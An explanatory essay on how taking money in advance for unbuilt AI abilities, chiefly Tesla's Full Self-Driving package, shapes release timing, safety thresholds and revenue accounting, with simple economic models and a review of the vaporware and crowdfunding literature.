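# Selling AI abilities before they exist, and the pressure this puts on release decisions

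## What it means to sell an AI ability in advance

Companies sometimes take money for AI abilities they have not finished building. A carmaker may charge for software that is meant to drive the car by itself one day, and an AI laboratory may raise funds from investors who expect a far better model than the one it has. An advance payment is money that a customer or investor hands over for an ability that does not yet work as promised. In return, the seller takes on a delivery obligation, which may rest on a contract, on consumer law, or only on people's expectations.

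Companies have long sold products before making them. Property developers sell flats from drawings, and small publishers print books with their subscribers' money. In those trades the seller usually knows how to make the product, and the buyer can tell when it has arrived. An AI developer, however, may not know whether its method will ever produce the promised ability, and a buyer may own a half-working version for years while the two sides disagree about whether it delivers what was promised. A company that has sold self-driving software in advance has a reason to release it, because it owes the software to customers, but also a reason to hold it back, because the software can injure people who never bought it.

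The longest-running and best-documented case is Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driving-automation package that the carmaker Tesla has sold since October 2016. Ten years later, drivers using it must still watch the road.

### Forms of advance payment

How much pressure an advance payment puts on the seller depends a good deal on its terms, including who holds the money until delivery, whether the seller has named a date, and who decides whether the ability has been delivered.

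| Form | Who holds the money | Date | Who decides that delivery has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit | The seller, until the buyer asks for it back | Usually an estimate | The buyer, who can still decline the product |
| Full preorder | The seller, subject to any right to cancel | Usually a shipping estimate | The seller, by shipping, even if the ability is not yet in the box |
| Paid option on a product already delivered | The seller | Often none | The seller, by switching the feature on |
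| Subscription bought for coming features | The seller, one billing period at a time | Rarely a firm one | The subscriber, by staying or cancelling |
| Enterprise contract with a roadmap (the vendor's plan of future features) | The vendor, for the term of the contract | A target quarter, seldom binding | Both sides, if they agreed on an acceptance test; otherwise mostly the vendor |
| Investment tied to a future ability | The company, which spends it on the work | Often just the month when the cash runs out | Investors, when they choose whether to fund the next round |

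Tesla has used several of these. In the spring of 2016 it asked for $1,000 to reserve a Model 3, a $35,000 car that Musk, its chief executive, expected at the end of 2017 if all went well (Crowe, 2016, *Tesla Model 3 Electric Car Comes with Autopilot*). A depositor has paid under 3 percent of the price and has no car yet, so walking away is easy if the terms allow a refund. Someone who buys FSD as an option has paid the option's full price and already has the car. The option is also tied to that car, so an owner who sells or scraps it before the feature arrives gets no use from the purchase.

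Subscriptions are harder to classify. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving Capability Subscriptions* offers "a suite of advanced driver-assistance features" by the month, and a subscriber who wants only help with lane changes and parking is paying for something that exists. Only the part of the fee paid in the hope of getting a driverless car is an advance payment, and the bill doesn't show how much that is. The distinction matters more than it did, because by September 2026 Tesla offered new customers FSD by subscription only. Su Yang (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a Chinese report on the company's results, says Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of that year, 67 percent more than a year earlier. More than 75 percent of its new cars in North America came with one, according to the same report.

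Investors have a less direct claim on the product than any of these customers. They buy shares in the AI company, and in most cases no contract entitles them to a working model by a given day. They still expect one, and a company that will need more money within the year can be under strong pressure to meet that expectation.

### Why AI suits this kind of sale

Companies can sell an ability in advance partly because of over-the-air updates, which send new software to a product after it has been sold. A carmaker that can do this may sell the hardware today and the ability later, without calling the car into a workshop. Tesla planned FSD this way from the beginning. It said in 2016 that it would release self-driving capability by over-the-air update once it had validated the software and had regulatory approval. The news site Electrek recalled this statement more than two years later, when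 neither the approval nor the capability had come. Krivevski (2016) reported on the day of the launch that Tesla would also enable lesser features remotely as it validated them. Remote updates also let a company release an ability to a few users first, widen access, or take the ability back.

Progress in AI is also hard to forecast. A driving system can handle an ordinary commute early in its development, and a video of that commute looks much like the finished product. But the system must still learn to handle many rare situations, and nobody knows how many. Musk explained the difficulty well in the spring of 2017, when he said that a car that crashes one time in a thousand works 99.9 percent of the time, but its owner would still be unwise to fall asleep in it. In the same answer, he guessed that drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years.

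This uncertainty makes it hard to judge a seller at the time of sale. A sincere optimist and a cynic can make the same offer at the same price, and for the first few years the buyer sees the same promise and partial updates from both.

### The Full Self-Driving offer of 2016

On October 19, 2016, Tesla published a blog post titled "All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware". CleanTechnica reprinted it in *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) with an enthusiastic introduction that included the words "The cars will drive themselves." Fehrenbacher (2016), in *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech*, was slightly less enthusiastic and described Tesla as moving aggressively toward self-driving cars.

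*In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, an August 2025 order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what Tesla offered. The order let certain California buyers sue as a group without deciding whether Tesla had misled anyone, and it describes the statements and payments in detail.

At a press conference on the day of the launch, Musk said that every car leaving the factory had the hardware for "Level 5 Autonomy", at a rate of about 2,000 cars a week. The term comes from a scale that SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines in its current edition; SAE is an engineering standards body. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives a plain version in NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*:

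- **Level 0:** the system gives warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking.
- **Level 1:** the system either steers or controls speed.
- **Level 2:** the system does both, and the driver remains fully responsible.
- **Level 3:** the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the system drives without any human driver, within a limited service area.
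- **Level 5:** the system drives without any human driver, on all roads and in all conditions.

FSD in customers' cars is a Level 2 system. According to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a person using such a system is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that "unsupervised" driving can only mean Level 4 or 5, since Level 3 still needs someone in the driver's seat. NHTSA's page on automated vehicles lists neither Level 4 nor Level 5 as available to consumers. The step from supervised to unsupervised driving is much larger than an ordinary software improvement, because it removes the attentive human who can catch the software's mistakes at Level 2.

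Tesla repeated the hardware claim on its website, where it said the cars had what they needed for full self-driving "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver". This added a standard of safety to what Tesla was selling. A car that drove itself but crashed more often than people do would not match the description, so Tesla could not fully meet its obligation just by releasing the software sooner.

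Musk also said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls, and would charge itself on the way. Tesla does not dispute that it has yet to provide this demonstration.

Thomas LoSavio, the named plaintiff, bought a new Tesla Model S in early 2017. He paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot, a package of driver-assistance features such as automatic parking, and another $3,000 for Full Self-Driving (FSD). The $3,000 is the clearer example of an advance payment, because Tesla did not market Enhanced Autopilot as full self-driving. LoSavio says he expected the self-driving software within a year or two. Tesla has charged from $3,000 to $15,000 for its optional packages, according to FindLaw's copy of *In re Tesla*.

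Tesla's Autopilot page told buyers that self-driving was "dependent upon extensive software validation and regulatory approval", which might vary from place to place, and gave no date. This appears to be a sensible safety clause, since Tesla can take time to validate the software without missing a written deadline. But it also gives buyers very little to enforce. Tesla decides when it has validated the software. A regulator decides on approval, but only after a company applies, and the plaintiff produced evidence that Tesla had never applied to deploy a vehicle of Level 3 or higher in California. If that is right, meeting either condition there depended on Tesla acting first. The US District Court for the Northern District of California left open whether the wording had lulled buyers into blaming regulators for a delay with technical causes.

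Tesla seems to have found the offer awkward. Electrek reports that the company removed FSD from its options list after about two years, citing "confusion", but kept selling it for $5,000 to buyers who asked.

### The promised dates

The written offer had no date, but Musk gave many, mostly on social media and investor calls. In May 2017 he said the coast-to-coast drive was "still on for end of year". In May 2019 he wrote that Tesla would do it that year, and that everyone with FSD would then be able to do the same. He also promised a million robotaxis by 2020.

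The more recent dates are for unsupervised driving itself. In January 2025 Musk said it would launch in Austin, Texas, by that June (Fortune, 2025). The service opened on time, with a safety monitor in each car. In July 2025 he said that owners would be able to add their own cars to Tesla's robotaxi network "confidently next year" (Mathews, *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn't directly own*, 2025). By April 2026 he was "just guessing" that customers' cars would get unsupervised driving in the fourth quarter (Electrek, *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas*, 2026).

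On October 21, 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, gave the latest forecast for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. He tied it to version 15 of the software and put it at "somewhere around Q2 next year" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Version 15 began to reach a first group of customers on November 21 (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*), but the target for unsupervised driving is still spring 2027.

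The promise has changed along with the date. Elluswamy described owners placing their cars in Tesla's own Robotaxi fleet, and Lambert (2026) concludes in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that a car would drive unsupervised only where that service runs, which is mostly in small parts of a few US cities. That is Level 4 autonomy, a step below the Level 5 claimed in 2016. The first cars are to be Model Ys (Mehrotra, 2026, *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*), so a Model S like LoSavio's would not be among them even ten years after purchase. Musk has conceded that the computer Tesla fitted from about 2019 to 2023 is inadequate for unsupervised driving (Bloomberg, 2026, *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive*), so many other cars cannot join without new equipment.

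Tesla is also preparing to sell a product that depends even more on the missing software. On the same October call, its vice-president of engineering, Lars Moravy, said the company was trying to get the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, to customers by the end of 2026. Dow observes that this is some months before the date for the software a private owner needs to use the car.

Tesla's ten years of missed dates are weak evidence of either recklessness or restraint. Tesla may have had software that it judged too dangerous to release for use without a driver, or it may have had nothing that worked well enough for the company to consider releasing it.

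### Release decisions, safety thresholds and release gates

A release decision is a company's choice to give users a system or feature, widen access to it, or withdraw it. A product that changes by over-the-air update involves many such decisions. A safety threshold is the level of risk, or of evidence about risk, at which the company is willing to release. A release gate is a concrete test or condition that must be met before release, such as a score, an approval or a manager's sign-off.

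A company can change its threshold and its gates independently. Suppose it will accept a driverless car only if the car is at least twice as safe as a human driver. That is its threshold. One of its gates might be a rule that the car must first complete ten million test miles without a serious crash. The company could keep this gate but quietly lower the threshold, for example by driving all the miles on easy roads. It could also drop the gate because it had found a better test, without changing the risk it would accept. Tesla's 2016 condition included two gates, validation and approval, but set no number for validation.

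When a company has taken money for an ability it has not built, the obligation to deliver may change the release date, the safety threshold, both or neither, compared with what the company would have done had it taken no money. If it hires more engineers and reaches the same standard sooner, only the date changes. If it accepts less evidence of safety and releases early, both change. The threshold could fall without affecting the date if something else, such as a regulator's timetable, determines when the release happens. An obligation with no deadline and no refunds might change neither. The threshold could also rise. A company that has promised something safer than a human driver, and expects its customers to hold it to that, might demand more evidence than it otherwise would.

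Outsiders can see when a company releases an AI ability and some of the checks the ability must pass first. They seldom see how well it must do to pass, and they never see what the same company would have decided if it hadn't taken money in advance.

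## How an advance payment can raise or lower the risk a seller accepts

The simple model below can show which terms of an advance sale should affect the release decision, and in which direction. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and it assumes a seller that cares only about money and knows its own risks far better than any real company does.

### A simple model of the release decision

A company has a product that works but sometimes fails. It can release the product now, or test and repair it for another quarter. The choice depends on four quantities:

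- *d* is the amount by which another quarter's work would cut the chance of a serious failure.
- *L* is the loss that the seller itself would bear from such a failure, through damages, recalls and lost sales.
- *B* is the ordinary profit that the seller forgoes by waiting.
- *c* is the extra cost of waiting that comes from the delivery obligation, such as refunds, penalties or lost funding.

On average, waiting saves the seller *d* × *L* and costs it *B* + *c*. The seller therefore releases now if

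*B* + *c* > *d* × *L*

and the largest safety gain it will forgo is (*B* + *c*) / *L*.

If *L* is $2 billion and *B* is $20 million, a company that has sold nothing in advance (*c* = 0) will forgo a safety gain of up to 1 percentage point. A company that has taken customers' money and would lose $40 million in refunds by waiting will forgo up to 3 points. If another quarter of testing would cut the chance of a serious failure by 2 points, that testing would be worth $40 million to either company. The company without advance payments would wait, because waiting would cost it only $20 million, but the company facing refunds would release, because waiting would cost it $60 million.

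Repeating this calculation every quarter shows how much risk remains at release. Suppose the chance of a serious failure is 8 percent today, and more work would cut it to 4 percent after one quarter, 2 percent after two, 1.2 percent after three and 0.8 percent after four. The company with no advance payments waits two quarters, because each cuts the risk by more than 1 point, and releases at 2 percent. If delay costs the other company $40 million every quarter, it waits only one quarter and releases at 4 percent, accepting twice the risk.

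A seller can be under pressure to release a model quickly even when it owes nothing to a buyer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, warns that an AI developer that delays a model for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. That loss is part of *B*. In a close race, *B* may be so large that an advance payment makes little difference to the risk the seller accepts.

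### Which costs of delay count

In the example, the seller loses the $40 million for good, but under many obligations a delay only postpones the payment. If customers will pay the same $40 million one quarter later, and capital costs the company 10 percent a year, waiting costs about $1 million. That adds 0.05 points, rather than 2, to the safety gain the company is willing to forgo. For a startup with three months of cash left, however, a late payment could end the company.

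A deadline concentrates the cost in one period. If customers may cancel from July 1, *c* is high in the quarter before that date and falls back towards zero once the company has missed it and paid the refunds. The company can then be patient again, at least until it announces a new date.

*c* includes only the costs that an early release would avoid. If buyers can enforce a promise of safety like the one Tesla made in 2016, the seller gains little by releasing a more dangerous version early, because it will owe the refunds anyway. The advance payment might even increase *L*. If a serious accident led customers to reclaim $400 million, *L* would rise from $2 billion to $2.4 billion, and the 3 points of risk the seller accepts would fall to 2.5.

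Investors can impose a cost too. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed deadlines for introducing products, and found that announcing the delay reduced a firm's market value by 5.25 percent on average. For a company worth $1 billion, that would be $52.5 million, close to the $60 million in the example. The fall probably includes both *B* and *c*, since shareholders would value a company less for lost sales even if it had promised nothing.

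### Money that the seller can keep

Suppose the customers' payments are non-refundable and the seller has promised no release date. Waiting triggers no refunds or penalties, so *c* is close to zero. *B* is also smaller, because many of the people who would have bought the product at release have already paid for it. If *B* falls to $10 million, the seller will forgo a safety gain of at most 0.5 points. In the quarterly example, it would wait three times and release at a risk of 1.2 percent. This makes it more cautious than a company that sold nothing in advance, even though it cares no more about safety.

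The seller may also never deliver. The calculation assumes that the product is nearly ready, but finishing it costs money. If that cost is more than later sales would bring in, a seller that looks only at money has no reason to finish. The original FSD purchase came fairly close to this case, although Tesla had another reason to deliver because it could not count part of the money as revenue until it did. *B* is larger now that Tesla sells FSD by the month than it was when most customers paid once, because subscribers can leave and a car that really drove itself would attract new ones.

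### When other people bear the harm

So far *L* has stood for the seller's own loss, which can be much smaller than the harm. When a driverless car injures a pedestrian, its maker bears only the part of the loss that courts, regulators and customers impose on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same gap for AI in general, noting that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Its example is an AI system used to make intimate images of people without their consent, where the victims suffer the psychological and social harm.

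If a serious failure does $2 billion of harm and the seller bears only $500 million of it, every figure in the example is four times as large.

| Terms of the sale | *B* | *c* | Safety gain forgone if the seller bears $2 billion | Safety gain forgone if it bears $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing sold in advance | $20 million | $0 | Up to 1 point | Up to 4 points |
| Refunds if the seller waits | $20 million | $40 million | Up to 3 points | Up to 12 points |
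| Non-refundable, no date | $10 million | About $0 | Up to 0.5 points | Up to 2 points |

The same $40 million obligation adds 2 points when the seller bears all the harm and 8 points when it bears a quarter. At the limit of 12 points, the seller would expose itself and others to an extra $240 million of expected harm to save itself $60 million. When it bears a quarter of the harm, even a seller with non-refundable money would forgo 2 points, twice what a company with no advance payments would forgo if it bore the full loss. Liability can therefore matter more than the terms of the advance payment.

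*L* can fall to almost nothing for a company that supplies a model to other businesses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses game theory to study AI supply chains in which a model provider and the firms that build on its model can each invest in safety, then bargain over the access fee. The paper assumes that the firms bear safety-related costs, while the provider is not liable for accidents and suffers no direct damage to its reputation. The provider can therefore earn a return on safety only through the fees the firms pay. Under the release formula, almost any *c* would be enough to make such a provider release early, unless its clients will pay more for a safer model or refuse a dangerous one.

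A company can also release a model to some users before others. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, modelled the release of an AI model that helps both people who attack computer systems and people who defend them. If both groups get it at the same time, the defenders may gain nothing, because the attackers improve as fast as they do. Giving defenders a head start adds protection, and the best length for it balances that protection against the opportunity cost of delaying general release. This opportunity cost resembles *B*. If the company had already sold access to the general public, it would also have to count *c*, and would probably give defenders a shorter head start.

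### Announcing a product before it is ready

Economists have studied promised products for decades, mostly because they worried about competition. "Vaporware" is a mocking name for products that companies announce and then deliver very late or never. The best-known early dispute concerned IBM's System/360 computers of the 1960s. *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005) recounts that the US Department of Justice accused IBM of announcing the machines far too early to hurt its rivals. Fisher and colleagues (1983) defended the practice and argued that a firm breaking its promises would soon suffer "a loss of credibility and sales".

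Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that even an honest product announcement can do harm. They assumed network effects, where a product is worth more to each user when more people use compatible products. People who switch early to a new standard bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else, so a good new product may fail to catch on. An announcement can help the new product succeed by persuading some buyers to wait, which keeps the old product's user base from growing. The buyers who wait may be better off, but people who already own the old product may lose because other users choose the new one. Later buyers who would have preferred the old product may also lose.

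There is some evidence that announcements hold buyers back. Dranove and Gandal (2000) found that the announcement of DIVX, an incompatible rival format, slowed the early adoption of DVD.

Farrell and Saloner considered only true announcements, while Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) allowed false ones, aimed at competitors instead. In their model, a firm announces a product it does not expect to deliver on time so that its competitors will give up on developing their own. They also found that 47 percent of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995 arrived more than three months late. They assume that a false announcement carries a penalty for the firm, but Choi and colleagues object that they do not explain where the penalty comes from. This matters for release decisions too, because the penalty for a broken promise is part of *c*, and we cannot use a model that simply assumes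 the penalty to identify which sellers it will affect.

In Levy's (1996) *Vaporware*, the penalty for lying about a release date comes from what buyers believe. A firm can upgrade its product at date 3, 4 or 5, and buyers do not know which. They will pay more for the current version if they expect the upgrade in the next period. A firm that can deliver at date 3 has no reason to lie. But when buyers think an early upgrade is likely, slower firms may also announce date 3 and charge more until that date passes. Buyers then revise their opinion of the firm. In one version of the game, the firm that will be ready at date 4 tells the truth, because buyers who caught it lying would assume it was the slowest type and pay little in the next period. The slowest firm still lies because it has little reputation to protect.

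Choi and colleagues reached a similar result about quality. In their model, a firm tells buyers how good its next product will be, and buyers decide whether to wait for it. If this happens only once, buyers learn nothing from the claim, because the firm wants them to wait whether or not the product will be good. If the firm will sell another product later, it may admit that the first one is mediocre so that buyers believe its next claim, provided its research is strong. A firm with weak research has less to gain from honesty, so it exaggerates.

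Both a broken promise and an accident can lose a company future sales, so *c* and *L* rise together as those sales grow. It is therefore unclear whether the most capable AI companies will feel the most pressure to keep their promises. Buyers also don't always lose faith as quickly as Fisher and colleagues expected. Tesla has missed many promised dates and its FSD subscriptions have kept growing, though subscribers are also paying for driver assistance that already works.

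The firms in Levy's model and in the model by Choi and colleagues do not make safety decisions. Levy's firm can lie about being ready at date 3, but it cannot skip tests to ship then. In the model by Choi and colleagues, chance determines the new product's quality, and even the worse version is better than what is already on sale. A company with unfinished driving software, however, can meet an announced date by releasing a riskier product or a more limited one. Tesla did the latter when it opened its Austin robotaxi service on time with a safety monitor in each car.

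### Taking the money before doing the work

Crowdfunding is closer to the sale of FSD than an announcement is, because an announcement alone brings in no money for the new product. In crowdfunding, many people each pledge a modest sum towards a project, usually in return for the finished product. On platforms such as Kickstarter, the creator receives the money before making the product. This creates a moral hazard, because a creator who already has the money may be better off not finishing the work.

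Strausz (2017), in *A Theory of Crowdfunding*, modelled an entrepreneur who has no money and needs a fixed investment to develop a product. Consumers either want it or don't, and the entrepreneur learns from their pledges how many do. After receiving the money, she can "run" and keep a share α of it. She could do this by leaving the country, but also by delivering something useless that fits the description or by claiming convincingly that the project failed.

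Suppose development costs $600,000, each unit costs $400 to make, customers will pay $1,000, and α is one half. Each sale contributes $600 toward development, so the project is worth doing if at least 1,000 people want the product. With 1,500 backers, the entrepreneur receives $1.5 million. She keeps $300,000 after her costs if she delivers, but $750,000 if she runs. She would need 6,000 backers for delivering to pay as well as running.

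Strausz proposes deferring part of the payment. The entrepreneur first gets only the $600,000 she needs for development, and gets the rest after she has developed the product. Running is now worth $300,000, so 1,500 backers are enough to make delivery equally attractive. In general, deferral prevents running if the number of backers is at least (1 + α) times the number that would justify the project. Some worthwhile projects still do not go ahead, in this case those with between 1,000 and 1,500 interested buyers.

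Strausz also claimed that real crowdfunding platforms can achieve the best possible arrangement even when only the entrepreneur knows her costs. In a comment on the paper, Hurkens and Ellman (2018) argue that this claim depends on an untenable condition, roughly that consumers can still opt out after learning the costs. The arithmetic above assumes the costs are known, so it does not need this condition.

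Kickstarter pays creators all the pledged money at once, but Strausz points out that a creator also hopes to sell to people who did not pledge. Those people pay only once the product exists, so their money works as a deferred payment and gives the creator a reason to deliver. This incentive was weaker for FSD because Tesla kept selling the unfinished software to new buyers for years, collecting their money without first having to deliver to earlier customers.

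Belavina, Marinesi and Tsoukalas (2019) distinguish the risk that an entrepreneur takes the money and delivers nothing from the risk that she misrepresents what the product will do, and show that the two together can be worse than either alone. Most AI sales don't fit the first kind of fraud. Misrepresentation is the more likely problem when a buyer has trouble telling a finished ability from a half-finished one.

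Strausz leaves out "any uncertainty concerning the development of the product" and the possibility that the product hurts someone, which affects how well his remedy applies to AI. Holding back $900,000 until delivery gives the entrepreneur a reason to finish, but if she would lose that money by missing a date, it also becomes part of *c* and encourages her to finish too soon. Deferred payment protects buyers from a seller who never delivers, but it guards against an unsafe release only if the definition of delivery includes a safety standard.

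### How late crowdfunded products arrive

*Dynamics of Crowdfunding* (Mollick, 2014) examined Kickstarter projects in design and technology that were funded and had promised delivery before July 2012. Of 471 projects, 381 had a clear outcome. Three had issued refunds and 11 had apparently stopped answering their backers, a direct failure rate of 3.6 percent. The projects that stopped answering had raised a total of $21,324, compared with nearly $4.5 million for the rest.

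Late delivery was far more common than fraud. Only 24.9 percent of the projects delivered on time, and 33 percent had not delivered by the time Mollick checked. The late projects were 2.4 months behind on average, and the delay was still growing for those that had yet to deliver. Mollick (2015) later surveyed 47,188 backers for *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter* and estimated that about 9 percent of funded projects fail to deliver, with a possible range of 5 to 14 percent. In *Characteristics of On-time and Late Reward Delivery Projects*, Tran and Lee (2017) cite Kickstarter's figure that 35 percent of backers did not receive their rewards on time, and found that simpler projects were more often on time.

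The pattern is roughly what the release model predicts for a low *c*. Mollick notes that creators had no clear legal obligation to deliver, and most took longer than they had promised. But he doubts they delayed on purpose. The creators of the 50 best-funded projects of 2012 blamed manufacturing trouble, shipping, changes of scale and scope, and certification they had not expected. A project that raised ten times its goal was half as likely to deliver at any given time as one that just reached its goal, even after Mollick allowed for the project's size. He recorded when the products arrived but not how safe they were, so the quarter that delivered on time may have planned better, built something simpler or tested less.

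## How prepaid features appear in a company's accounts

A company that has collected a customer's money often cannot report all of it as revenue until it delivers the features it promised. This gives the company a reason to release those features even when buyers cannot get refunds and the release will bring in no more cash from them. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the money the company has yet to report as revenue and on what it says it still owes customers.

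### From payment to revenue

US companies follow an accounting standard called ASC 606, "Revenue from Contracts with Customers". Under this standard, a company earns revenue when it delivers what it promised, even if the customer paid earlier. The company splits a sale into performance obligations, which are separate promises to provide a good or a service. It then divides the price among them, in proportion to what each would cost if sold alone, and reports each part as revenue when it keeps that promise. Until then, any part the customer has already paid is deferred revenue. This counts as a liability, like a debt, although the company owes a product or service instead of money and can usually spend the cash as it likes.

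Suppose a buyer pays $50,000 for a car. The company assigns $40,000 to the car itself, $4,000 to driver-assistance features that already work, $4,000 to a feature it has not released, and $2,000 to eight years of internet connection and software updates. It releases the missing feature after two years. (These numbers are invented.)

| Event | Cash received | Revenue reported | Deferred revenue left |
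|---|---|---|---|
| The company delivers the car | $50,000 | $44,000 | $6,000 |
| Two years of connection and updates pass | $0 | $500 | $5,500 |
| The company releases the missing feature | $0 | $4,000 | $1,500 |
| Six more years of connection and updates pass | $0 | $1,500 | $0 |

On the day of the release, the company reports $4,000 of revenue but has no more money in the bank than the day before. It has few new costs to subtract, because it probably counted most of the cost of writing the software as research spending in earlier years. Nearly all of the $4,000 therefore becomes profit before tax.

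Tesla's *Form 10-K*, the company's annual report for 2025, describes much the same treatment. Tesla recognizes revenue from FSD features "when functionality is delivered to the customer", and revenue from maintaining them over time. It spreads revenue from connectivity, software updates and unlimited free charging evenly, generally over the time it expects the buyer to own the car. To divide the price among these items, Tesla considers factors including its own costs and what other companies charge for similar options. This must be difficult for a self-driving car, since consumers can't yet buy one anywhere.

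Tesla records customer deposits on undelivered products under accrued liabilities, separately from the deferred revenue balance that includes FSD. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 listed $1,742 million of these deposits (Tesla, 2026).

### What Tesla's balance contains

Tesla's deferred revenue from FSD and several other services grew slightly in both 2024 and 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
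| Balance at the start of the year | $3,536 million | $3,599 million |
| Added | $1,343 million | $1,083 million |
| Changes to existing contracts, including exchange rates | −$92 million | +$141 million |
| Recognized as revenue | −$1,188 million | −$956 million |
| Balance at the end of the year | $3,599 million | $3,867 million |

These figures also cover internet connectivity, free use of Tesla's Supercharger stations and over-the-air updates. Tesla does not report FSD separately, so $3,867 million is an upper bound on the FSD revenue it had yet to recognize at the end of 2025, and the actual amount could be much smaller.

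Tesla's deferred revenue balance for Full Self-Driving (FSD) can be less than what buyers have paid or might claim back, because it excludes revenue Tesla has already recognized. If someone paid $8,000 for the package and Tesla has since recognized $6,000 of it, only $2,000 remains in the balance, but the buyer might still ask a court for the full $8,000.

Tesla expected to recognize $904 million of the balance, or about 23 percent, during 2026, and the rest later as it delivered products or as service periods ran. Musk had said that owners would be able to add their cars to the robotaxi network that year. Either Tesla's accountants did not expect existing customers to get unsupervised driving in 2026, or only a small part of the balance depended on it, because otherwise the forecast should have been much higher.

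By the end of March 2026 the balance had reached $4.00 billion, of which Tesla expected to recognize $941 million within 12 months. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* for the third quarter shows $4.661 billion of current deferred revenue on September 30, meaning revenue Tesla expects to earn within a year. That figure covers the whole company, including customers who have paid in advance for large batteries. Deferred revenue from batteries and other energy products alone was $2.17 billion in March. The September figure therefore does not show that Tesla owed FSD buyers more than in the spring.

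### What a release adds to reported profit

In the best-known example, Tesla made its FSD beta software available in the fourth quarter of 2022 to nearly everyone in North America who had bought the package, and reportedly recognized about $324 million of deferred revenue as a result. Tesla's operating profit (profit before interest and tax) was roughly $3.9 billion that quarter, so the release raised it by about 9 percent.

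Tesla has earned much less in recent quarters, so a release of the same size would now matter more. The table uses operating profits from Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) and, for the last quarter, from Xinhua's *Tesla's Q3 net profit falls 43 pct* (2026). It assumes the release adds no costs.

| Quarter | Actual operating profit | Increase from recognizing another $324 million |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $923 million | 35 percent |
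| Q3 2025 | $1,624 million | 20 percent |
| Q4 2025 | $1,409 million | 23 percent |
| Q1 2026 | $941 million | 34 percent |
| Q2 2026 | $398 million | 81 percent |
| Q3 2026 | $718 million | 45 percent |

According to Xinhua, Tesla attributes the latest fall in operating profit mainly to spending on AI and other research, higher stock-based pay, and lower income from selling regulatory credits to other carmakers. These factors have little to do with whether FSD is ready, but they make deferred revenue more valuable to a manager who wants to report a good quarter.

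At the end of 2025 the balance slightly exceeded Tesla's net profit for the year, $3,794 million. Tesla could not recognize the whole balance as revenue through one software release, because part of it pays for years of connectivity and charging.

In cash terms, this is a weak reason to release early. Tesla already has the customers' money, and at the end of September 2026 it held about $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments. If it waits another quarter, it will report the same revenue three months later. Investors can also subtract a one-time gain when they judge the company's performance, if the company discloses its size. A seller that cares only about money, like the one in the release model, would add almost nothing to *c* for deferred revenue.

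Managers may care about reported profit for other reasons, such as having led investors to expect a certain result or having pay that depends on it. They would be most tempted near the end of a weak quarter, when a feature is almost ready and the company could release it in either the last week of September or the first week of October. The 2022 release is not a good example of this, because Tesla was making a lot of money at the time and an extra 9 percent seems a poor reason to give unfinished driving software to so many people.

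### Who decides what counts as delivered

Under ASC 606, a company can recognize revenue when the customer gains control of the promised product. The standard has no separate safety threshold. A company that has promised a driver-supervised feature can fulfil that promise by releasing the feature, even if the driver must take over often.

Managers therefore have to judge what they promised, how much of the price to assign to it, and when customers have received it. Auditors review these judgments, but outsiders can see little of them. In Tesla's accounts, for example, changes to existing contracts added $141 million to the balance in 2025 after removing $92 million the year before. Tesla does not say how much came from exchange rates and how much from new estimates.

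Tesla's description of what it owes is also narrower than the offer it made in 2016. Its report for 2025 describes the obligation as access to "FSD (Supervised)" features and their ongoing maintenance, and the list of deferred items does not mention unsupervised driving. Some of the deferred revenue may still be for abilities that Tesla has not released, but the accounts do not show how much. Someone who bought the package in 2017 may reasonably think that Tesla still owes them a car that drives itself, while Tesla may have recognized most of their payment as revenue years ago.

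The timing of revenue recognition affects the incentive to finish the product. Once Tesla has recognized a buyer's payment, giving that buyer unsupervised driving adds no revenue from the original sale. If Tesla had deferred the whole price until the car could drive itself, it would have kept a strong accounting reason to deliver, but all of that revenue would have depended on a single release decision. Splitting the package into many small features reduces the revenue that depends on any one release. It also lets the company recognize most of the revenue when it releases the easier features, which leaves little for the hardest one.

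### From one large debt to a monthly one

Tesla's move to FSD subscriptions changes what it owes new customers. AskFuzz's *tesla faces cash burn test as ai spending hits 25b*, a summary of the company's second-quarter results, says Tesla had stopped offering the one-time purchase in most markets and expected much of its future software revenue to come from subscriptions. A subscription cost $99 a month in October 2025, according to Trefis' *Tesla’s Q3 Earnings And Metrics You May Have Missed* (2025).

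With a monthly subscription, the company usually earns the fee as the month passes. It has at most a few weeks of each customer's money deferred at any time, so it does not build up a large balance that a later release could turn into revenue. It also gets its cash more slowly. At $99 a month, a customer would take more than three years to pay the $4,000 that the buyer in the earlier example paid on the first day for the missing feature.

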